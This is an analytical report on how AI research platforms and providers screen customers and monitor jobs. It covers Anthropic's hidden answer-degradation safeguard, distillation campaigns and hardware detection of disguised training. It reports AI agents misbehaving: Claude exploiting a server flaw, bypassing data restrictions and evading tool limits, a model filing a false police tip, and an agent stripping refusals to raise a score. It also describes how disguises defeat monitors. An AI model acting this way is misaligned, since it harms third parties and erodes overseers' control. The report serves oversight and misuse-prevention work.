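The White House responded on 5 November 2026 with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers will have to check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and verify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will maintain the list of hazards and test the screening. But the policy binds only buyers with federal life sciences funding, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. A private buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't check.

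Research platforms may learn more from the commercial pressure in this story than from the technology. A platform that asks awkward questions about an experiment could also lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't, and it would have no official list to justify the delay.

### When safety research also advances capabilities

Experiments that reduce a model's refusals are hard to judge because a dishonest customer can misuse them. Other techniques are hard to judge even when the customer is honest, because they advance both safety and capability. Training a model to find mistakes in its own reasoning can make it more reliable, but it also makes the model better at long tasks without supervision. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

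A platform concerned about speeding up frontier model development can't judge a requested experiment by its technique. Scale is somewhat more informative, since a method tested on a small model is further from use than the same method in a large training pipeline. But developers routinely try ideas on small models first, so a small experiment may be the first stage of a large one. Publication plans help a little, but publishing a method also makes it available to everyone.

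For this harm, a platform can probably learn more from the customer's resources and other projects than from the code, because only a company with a large cluster could quickly apply the result at a dangerous scale.

### Projects made of harmless parts

A harmful experiment can be hard to recognise from one of its parts, just as the DNA companies could not see what their competitors were shipping to the same address. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each divided into subtasks, six on average, that were chosen to look benign separately.

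Research platforms can address this problem in a way that cloud providers can't. When a customer gives the agent a whole project, the platform sees that the dataset from one job feeds into a later training run, while the cloud provider sees only two rentals. Swaminathan and colleagues tested how much this wider view helps. They found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved each of the agent's tool calls, although the sequence as a whole was unsafe. SciTrace, which judges each call together with all the earlier ones, caught 63 of the 80 (78.8%).

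In information science, the field closest to machine learning, SciTrace caught only 9 of 14 unsafe sequences. The team suggests that SciTrace looks mainly for patterns typical of making dangerous substances, while the information science cases involved data misuse. Another AI model, GPT-4o, labelled which sequences were unsafe, so the exact rates depend on its labels. The checks also lengthened each run by 37% to 44%, which seems acceptable for research that takes hours or days.

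A platform gets this benefit only if it keeps and reviews a record of earlier jobs. It also needs to link accounts that belong to the same customer, which raises all the same identification problems. It still won't see work the customer does on a laptop or on another platform. IFP's model of DNA screening suggests that checks by a small share of suppliers achieve almost nothing, and that the benefits rise quickly only after 50% to 60% take part. The share of research platforms that would need to take part is unknown.

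The first job in a project may contain no evidence of harm, because the customer hasn't yet asked for anything harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a monitor credit only if it flags a harmful sequence before the harm occurs, but not too early. A platform can follow the same principle by approving one job at a time and checking the project's whole record again before each new job. This check matters most just before the customer downloads a trained model, because the platform can't control the weights afterwards.

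## What happened when Anthropic limited help with frontier model development?

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to screen out frontier model development across its whole customer base. It released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that gave weaker answers to people doing this work, and it did not intend to tell them when this happened. Within about two days it abandoned the secrecy but kept the restriction.

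Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user. In a paragraph on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic added a restriction on "frontier LLM development". Its three examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares huge amounts of text and feeds it to a new model), distributed training infrastructure (which splits one training run across many chips) and chip design.

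Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original version of a paragraph that Anthropic has since rewritten. Under the original wording, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with frontier model development, but less effectively and with no visible sign to the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

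### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples, without specifying which it used.

**Prompt modification** changes a prompt before the model processes it. If a customer asked how to keep 4,000 GPUs synchronized during training, the provider's software could add an instruction to answer only in general terms.

**Steering vectors** work inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can find a direction *v* in those numbers that goes with a certain behaviour, for instance by averaging *h* over texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over texts that don't. The provider then adds some of that direction while the model is running:

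$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets how strongly this pushes the model towards the behaviour. A provider could pick a direction associated with vague or elementary answers, without changing the prompt or the weights.

**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small add-on to the model. In its best-known form, a large table of weights *W* stays fixed and training produces two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the provider adds to it:

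$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the add-on contains about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 67 million in *W*. The add-on is small enough that a provider can easily switch it on only for flagged requests.

A customer can't tell these methods apart, or tell any of them from an ordinary bad answer. To notice the difference, someone would have needed to send the same requests many times to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and few people had access to Mythos 5.

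The methods were also hard to target precisely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress, but researchers would also want to know how the answers went wrong, which that assurance doesn't cover.

### Why Anthropic wanted the restriction

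Anthropic's first reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. It worried that other developers would use Fable 5 to build systems as risky as Anthropic's "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was still well below the level of its human engineers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. These positions are compatible because a model can help a rival without replacing the rival's staff, but they make the restriction a precaution against a modest speed-up that might grow.

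The second reason was that a contract mostly restrains people who intend to keep it. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but a classifier also affects customers who would accept those terms and then ignore them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless.

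These reasons would justify different exemptions. Concern about weak safeguards would justify full access for developers with strong ones, while concern about competition would justify it for university groups with nothing to sell. Anthropic described neither exemption. Its classifiers screen tasks by the topic of the request, regardless of who the customer is.

### The reversal

Researchers began to object within hours. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". By the next day Anthropic had amended the system card.

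Under the new arrangement, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to the latest Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal by default, with a code for the reason, and can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. (This safeguard had nothing to do with the government's June directive on the same model, although Fable 5 did gain another classifier when it returned on 1 July, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports.)

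Anthropic's developer team gave a practical reason for the original secrecy in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If users can see when a safeguard blocks them, they can reword a request until it gets through, so the classifier has to cover a wide area around the forbidden topic. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower boundary, so it catches very few innocent requests and takes less time to build.

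Anthropic warned that giving up the secrecy might therefore lead to more false positives. Its visible safeguards on other topics were already producing them. On the day of the reversal, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8.

The changelog also records a smaller deletion, in which Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the hidden safeguard. The footnote was in a passage on the risk that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. An outside laboratory watching for such sabotage would have found it very hard to distinguish from the safeguard.

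### Objections to the secrecy

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued that the policy undermined trust. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI" and said he could no longer rely on the best available model in his own profession. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

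The most concrete problem for researchers was that hidden interference can corrupt an experiment. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5 compares two ways of dividing a training run among GPUs. The classifier flags the code for the second method, so the agent writes a slightly worse version. The second method then performs worse, and the researcher drops a good idea or publishes a false result. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help if the classifier flagged the same code each time. According to Understanding AI, critics also worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model, since a low score might reflect the safeguard.

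Even a low rate of interference was a problem, because nobody outside Anthropic could know which results it had affected. As mkotlikov noted in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the model neither refused such requests nor handed them to a weaker model. Some false positives were also likely, because code for training a small model looks much like code for training a frontier one. Scaling a training script from 8 GPUs to 8,000 takes a lot of engineering, but many of the files stay the same.

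Mowshowitz defended much of what Anthropic did, but agreed that the secrecy was a serious mistake. He argued that visibly downgrading ten times as many cases would disrupt people less than hidden downgrades, which would lead everyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning to suspect sabotage. By Anthropic's estimate, that means accepting visible blocks on 0.3% of traffic to avoid hidden interference with 0.03%. This seems clearly right for research use, because a researcher who sees a block can switch models or note the problem in the write-up.

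The change dealt with these objections for future work. Lambert had asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and Anthropic then did so. He credited the company for acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Objections to the restriction itself

Making the safeguard visible did not address the objection that Anthropic should not restrict this work at all. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be far better.

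The main complaint is about competition. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still lets itself use its top model for frontier research. A limit that applies to everyone except the leader does little to slow frontier development and may widen the leader's advantage. To defend the limit, Anthropic has to argue that it is a safer leader than the companies behind it. Someone who doubts that, or who fears concentrated power more than careless rivals, has no safety reason to accept the restriction. Ball thought the episode had also strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly, which would hurt safety policies unrelated to Anthropic's business.

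Open-model researchers have a more specific complaint. Lambert accepted that the safeguard would affect only a small percentage of users, but those users include the few people outside the big companies who study and build language models in the open. He considers their work important to safety because it spreads understanding of the technology. They need pretraining pipelines as much as a commercial laboratory does, and any good model they publish competes with Claude, even if they earn nothing from it.

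Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained on X that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their projects, Goldman reports. Anthropic's examples don't include models that read tumour scans, so his complaint holds only when the classifier flags such work by mistake.

Mowshowitz defends Anthropic by arguing that it was never going to give the public an unrestricted Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative to Fable 5 with some blocks was Opus 4.8 for everything. He also thinks a company may legitimately refuse to let rivals build competing products with its best model, whether its motive is safety, profit or both. According to Mowshowitz, Ball came to see Anthropic's remaining safeguards as crude but basically necessary.

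The first argument is persuasive for cybersecurity, because Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model for being so good at hacking. It is also persuasive for biology, because Anthropic thought an unrestricted Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It is weaker for frontier model development. Anthropic itself assessed the risk from automated AI research as well below its threshold, so it could probably have released Fable 5 without this block.

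How much performance the customer loses in a fallback depends on the task. On FrontierCode's hardest set of programming problems, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and the unrestricted Mythos 5 scored 88%.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

The revised June card contains no new estimate to replace the 0.03%. Anthropic wrote only that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research", and that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

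The safeguard was still in place in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions in a footnote that the company tested a fallback to Opus 5 for blocks related to AI research and development. The card has several sections on cybersecurity safeguards but none on this one. In the same test, behaviour got slightly worse on several measures when an older model took over a conversation, which matters for long agent runs.

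Anthropic offers exemptions in other fields. Vetted life scientists can apply for a version with looser biology safeguards, and there is a similar programme for cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in those two fields to apply, but not machine learning researchers. In the summaries of its 5.5 models on its Transparency Hub (2026), Anthropic describes limits on biology research for Opus 5.5, but mentions AI research as an ability it measures. Anthropic does not appear to have published an error rate for the frontier development classifier on any model.

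According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while continuing to block dual-use work such as virology. The 85% figure shows that most of what the classifier had been stopping was work Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that a classifier needs repeated tuning to learn which topics are in scope. The frontier development classifier may have improved in the same way, but outsiders can't check.

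OpenAI and Google don't appear to have announced a comparable classifier, though their terms restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that neither company has one, because an undisclosed safeguard would be hard to detect. People learned about Anthropic's hidden safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it.

### When every customer does machine learning

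For an automated research platform, 0.03% of Anthropic's general traffic is close to meaningless. That traffic includes people drafting emails and fixing websites, who never come near the restricted topics. A more useful number is the share of requests affected within the organisations that do. If nearly all the affected requests come from organisations that produce a share *s* of total traffic, the rate among them is

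$$r = \frac{0.03\%}{s}$$

Anthropic did not publish *s*, but a few possible values show how much depends on it.

| Share of all traffic from the affected organisations | Share of their requests affected |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |

The last row applies if the affected organisations, which make up 0.1% of the total, use Claude about as much as the average customer. AI developers probably use it far more, which would make the rate lower. A platform that calls Claude with its own key may also count as one organisation, however many researchers it serves.

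Agents raise the stakes because they send so many requests. At just 0.03% per request, a project with 300 requests has a chance of

$$1 - 0.9997^{300} \approx 8.6\%$$

of triggering the safeguard at least once, if the requests are independent. At 0.3% the chance is 59%. Requests within a project resemble one another, so in practice blocks would bunch together, sparing most projects and hitting a few again and again.

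Published tests also suggest specialised work triggers safeguards far more often than ordinary use. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, according to Anthropic's launch announcement as quoted by Interconnects. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't break that figure down by topic, and cybersecurity may account for most of it. Fable 5.1's refusal of a TasteVal task may be another example.

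A platform can measure its own refusal rate because Anthropic now returns a reason with each refusal. The platform should record which model wrote each piece of code and tell the customer when the model changes during a comparison. Otherwise fallbacks to another model, which the platform can now see, will still be hidden from the customer reading the results.

A platform that assigns the GPUs has an advantage over Anthropic if it wants to restrict frontier model development. Anthropic had to judge mostly from text, which customers can reword, so it wanted secrecy. The platform can set and publish a limit on the size of a training run, and customers could probe that limit repeatedly without getting a larger cluster. They could still use small runs to develop methods for a large one elsewhere.

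## What can monitoring catch once experiments are running?

Suppose a platform approves a project to make a company's support chatbot more helpful, after checking the customer, the data and the first training script. The agent runs the script and finds that the chatbot loses points whenever it declines to answer. Over the next twenty experiments, the agent filters refusals out of the training data because the score goes up each time. The customer ends up with a model without safeguards, though it never asked for one and every job still fits the approved description.

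A check at the start can't prevent this, because most of the project doesn't exist yet. A script can also do things its description leaves out. The platform therefore needs abuse monitoring, which means watching accounts and active jobs for signs of prohibited use and acting on them.

### When the agent causes the harm

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

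While doing a routine task for a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, and nobody spotted it for two months (Loupia, *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, 2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026), and left the name and contact fields empty.

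Customer screening could not have prevented any of this, because no dishonest customer was involved. Research agents are especially likely to run into restricted data, since many datasets require a licence form or an access token. An agent that bypasses these controls could train an honest customer's model on data the customer had no right to use.

The risk depends heavily on the task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, set Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. That 21% rate can't be applied to agents that tune chatbots, but it's high enough that an agent shouldn't be trusted merely because its instructions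 were harmless.

Reviewing logs afterwards can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. A fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

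A check that runs before each action can prevent harm instead of just recording it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that screens for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A research platform could put a similar classifier between its agent and the agent's tools. The classifier would no longer help once the agent had submitted a training script, because the script can contact websites without another tool call. So the platform also needs to restrict the script's network access, for example to only the storage and software libraries the script needs.

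### What a cloud provider's abuse team can see

Companies that rent out servers already have abuse teams, which deal mostly with stolen cards, cryptocurrency mining, spam and attacks on other networks. These teams often learn of a problem when a victim complains, but a harmful fine-tuning job has no victim while it is running.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what computing providers can observe, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with providers. Providers can use billing records, which are hard for customers to falsify, to work out the most computing any one job could have used. They also measure power use and traffic between machines, and some measure how busy each chip is. A customer can distort these measurements by rewriting the software, though this would probably slow the job down.

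Traffic to the outside world can be more revealing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to communicate little with external networks. If a supposed training job exchanges thousands of messages with a model provider's servers, it may be collecting answers for distillation, or it may just be using a model to grade its results. Because the messages are encrypted, the cloud provider can see only their destination, timing and volume, and can't tell which of these the job is doing.

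An abuse team can look for customers who have split a job among several accounts by checking for shared payment cards, IP addresses and devices, or for accounts that become active at the same times. These links can mislead, since a university, for example, may route thousands of unrelated researchers through a handful of IP addresses.

Cloud providers could answer many of these questions by inspecting customers' code and data, but they generally promise not to do so without permission, unless they need to keep the service running or comply with the law. Some hardware also makes inspection harder. Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can hide a customer's code and data even from the machine's owner.

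Model providers and research platforms handle prompts and code in readable form, but they may not keep them for long. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept logs from its developer service for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and has let some approved customers choose no retention. Anthropic found the January incident in August, which it could not have done if it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days.

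Longer retention builds up a store of unpublished research that a thief or a court order could expose. A reasonable compromise might be to keep code, job descriptions and dataset fingerprints (short strings computed from the files) for a year, and delete the datasets themselves much sooner.

### Recognising training from hardware signals

Heim and colleagues proposed workload classification, in which providers sort large jobs by type without opening customers' files. The provider would ask customers what they were running, compare their answers with signals from the hardware and investigate mismatches. Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy on an academic dataset, but the team warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

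Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more steps than running a finished model. Both pass data forward through the model to produce an output. Training then works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and updates the weights. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use dips briefly.

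Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this trace on nine types of GPU, using built-in counters that report power, temperature and memory use once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They also disguised training in 20 ways, for instance by mixing it with ordinary use of a model. The classifier caught every disguise it had learned from, but its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against new disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked.

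False alarms could be a bigger problem. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training, and it detected 98.9% of training. Suppose a cloud provider hosts 10,000 jobs that are only supposed to run finished models, and ten of them are secretly training. The share of flagged jobs that are really training would be

$$\frac{0.989 \times 10}{0.989 \times 10 + 0.0306 \times 9{,}990} \approx 3\%$$

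The provider would have to investigate about 316 jobs to find the ten.

Anyone who controls a machine's software can falsify its built-in counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU. They separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The hardest disguise to detect was mixing ordinary use with short bursts of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on. Their classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the dip in power.

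The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. That would be expensive for a company training a frontier model, but even a 69% reduction would raise the cost of a one-dollar fine-tuning job to only a little over three dollars.

Nearly every job on a research platform involves training, so the platform needs to know whether a job still matches what it approved, not just that a GPU is training something. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) presents a monitor that comes closer to this. It learns the electrical signature of the declared work, without any examples of prohibited work, and flags whatever looks different.

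The declared work in this test was running a model or sitting idle. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of declared use, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each GPU in a pool of 5,000, the platform would get

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 24}{8.8} \approx 13{,}600$$

false alarms a day, though an estimate based on one alarm is very rough.

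The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely, and its behaviour on permitted work showed no sign of the failure. A dishonest customer could try to cause the same failure by including some prohibited work in the first, approved run.

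Kimpson used a single GPU and a small model, and did not test an opponent who adapts to the monitor. Even a perfect version of the monitor would probably not detect that the chatbot project's model was losing its refusals, because training on one set of sentences draws much the same current as training on another. It might detect a job that was approved as an evaluation but began to train.

Measuring a whole data centre is harder than measuring one GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a simulation to test whether a meter at the facility's power input could detect training over a day of observation. Training with the best disguise went undetected in 13% of runs, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

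### Monitoring that exposes less

Hardware signals protect privacy because they reveal very little about a customer's research. Confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, might provide more detail with little loss of privacy. The chip could certify a particular fact, such as which dataset a job used, and the platform could verify it without seeing the data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists such checks among the possible uses of specialised hardware. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the techniques not yet fully proven in real data centres. Such a check would prove only that the customer used the approved dataset, so somebody would still have to establish that the dataset was harmless.

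Platforms can also summarise the activity of many customers at once. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has a model describe each conversation without personal details and then groups similar descriptions. Analysts see summaries of groups large enough to protect the privacy of the people in them. A research platform could use a similar system to notice a sudden rise in requests to weaken models' refusals, without staff reading each project. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides a lone customer doing something unusual, so the platform would still need checks on individual projects.

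### The distillation campaigns

Attempts to copy American models provide the best-documented test of monitoring, because the targeted companies have published figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that linked the accounts to the developer |
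|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

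The distillers' accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Hugging Face's ml-intern can go through 300 rounds in one project, so a researcher running two or three long projects would make as many requests. A per-account limit low enough to stop the distillers would therefore have stopped busy researchers too.

Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and sometimes received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity.

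The developers bought access through proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them.

Anthropic did not publish when each campaign began, so how long detection took is mostly unknown. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. However, MiniMax adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

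Google and OpenAI have also reported such attacks. The attack Google described involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

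The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with a classifier for distillation requests, four months after publicly naming Moonshot. If the agencies are right, neither the earlier detection nor the new classifier stopped Moonshot from getting the data.

Some details in the advisory are wrong. For instance, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Anthropic's own records support the general finding, so it doesn't depend on this date.

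In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate method but object to using it without permission and getting round restrictions on access. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors in the developers' progress.

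The agencies recommend watching for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. An honest customer of a research platform might reach maximum usage on the first day by asking an agent to run a large evaluation.

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. In June, Anthropic had abandoned similar secrecy for AI research requests after researchers objected that it could corrupt their experiments. The agencies report that the Chinese companies test answers for such countermeasures, so an honest researcher flagged by mistake may be less likely than a distiller to notice the altered answers.

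A research platform may have better evidence of distillation than the model provider, because it can see what happens to the answers. If one job collects 50,000 answers from Claude and the next trains a model on them, the platform knows this is distillation and only needs to find out whether Anthropic authorised it. It also has a strong reason to check, because if it uses its own API key for Claude, Anthropic may blame it for the traffic and cut off all its customers.

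### What to do about a suspicious job

Asking the customer for an explanation is the mildest response, and it gives someone whose agent has drifted from its task a chance to correct the project. The law rarely prevents a platform from asking, though the question may alert a dishonest customer to what the platform has noticed.

Pausing the job gives the platform time to investigate. Training software normally saves its progress at intervals, so an innocent customer may lose only a few minutes of computing. The contract should say when the platform may pause work or withhold a finished model. Otherwise, a customer who misses a deadline might have a claim for damages.

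Closing an account is technically easy, but the distillation campaigns show that a determined customer can just open another. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. EU data protection law also limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect individuals, so a platform should let a person review the closure.

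A platform can usually close an account and refund the balance. But if a US platform discovers that a customer is on the Treasury's main sanctions list, it generally has to freeze any prepaid credit and report it to the Treasury within ten business days.

Telling other providers about a banned customer can stop that customer from moving to another platform. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, which covers many online services, usually lets them give other companies account records, such as IP addresses, but requires consent or another exception before they share the contents of a customer's files. In Europe, IP addresses can count as personal data, so even sharing those needs a legal basis.

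Competition law also limits coordination between companies. They can share evidence of an attack and decide separately what to do, but an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer could look like an illegal boycott.

The US government has offered to take part in this exchange. In April 2026 the White House planned to share information about distillation with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare's writers doubted that the plan would worry China's AI developers.

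Reporting a customer to the government is mostly voluntary. American banks must report suspicious transactions and have legal protection when they do, but research platforms have no general equivalent, and a proposed duty to report foreign customers' large training runs never took effect. The Stored Communications Act restricts voluntary disclosure of customers' content to both companies and the government, but restricts disclosure of account records only to the government. Its exceptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life, when disclosure is allowed but not required. EU law requires hosting companies to notify the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

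If a platform's only concern is that a frontier developer has weak safeguards, the platform has no offence to report, but it can still decline further work under its own terms.

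## What does screening cost legitimate research?

When a platform pauses jobs, questions customers or closes accounts, most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. Harmful jobs are rare, so even an accurate check flags far more legitimate jobs than harmful ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a platform runs 1,000,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are harmful. (These figures are invented.) Its check catches 95% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In an average month it produces

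$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \text{ correct alarms}, \qquad 0.005 \times 999{,}990 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

The platform could instead check only its 10,000 largest jobs. Say these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones.

| Invented monthly figures | Check every job | Check the largest 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct alarms | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 50 |
| Harmful jobs examined but missed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
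| Harmful jobs never examined | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms per correct alarm | 526 | 6.6 |

If the platform checks every job and automatically refuses whatever it flags, it turns away 526 legitimate jobs for each harmful one it stops. That would be hard to justify unless the harm were catastrophic. Human review turns most of those refusals into delays, but at an hour per flagged job it would take about 31 full-time reviewers. Each of them would see a harmful job only about once every three months.

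With the narrower check, one person could review all the alarms in a third of their working time, and about one alarm in eight would be correct. That makes it practical to pause a flagged job until someone has reviewed it. Refusing flagged jobs automatically still seems harsh, because most of the affected customers would be honest.

The narrower check works well only because I assumed that most harmful jobs are large. That may be true of unauthorised frontier training, but harmful fine-tuning can cost a dollar. If harmful jobs were spread evenly across all sizes, checking the largest 10,000 each month would catch roughly one harmful job every ten months and produce 50 false alarms a month.

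Real checks can also be much less accurate than the hypothetical one. This platform would get about 2 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones at the detection and false-alarm rates Egler and colleagues measured when their AI auditor could read only the training data.

### Researchers without an institution

How much a refusal hurts depends on what else the researcher can use. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A researcher with four GPUs can continue slowly after a refusal, but a student with only a laptop may have to give up the project.

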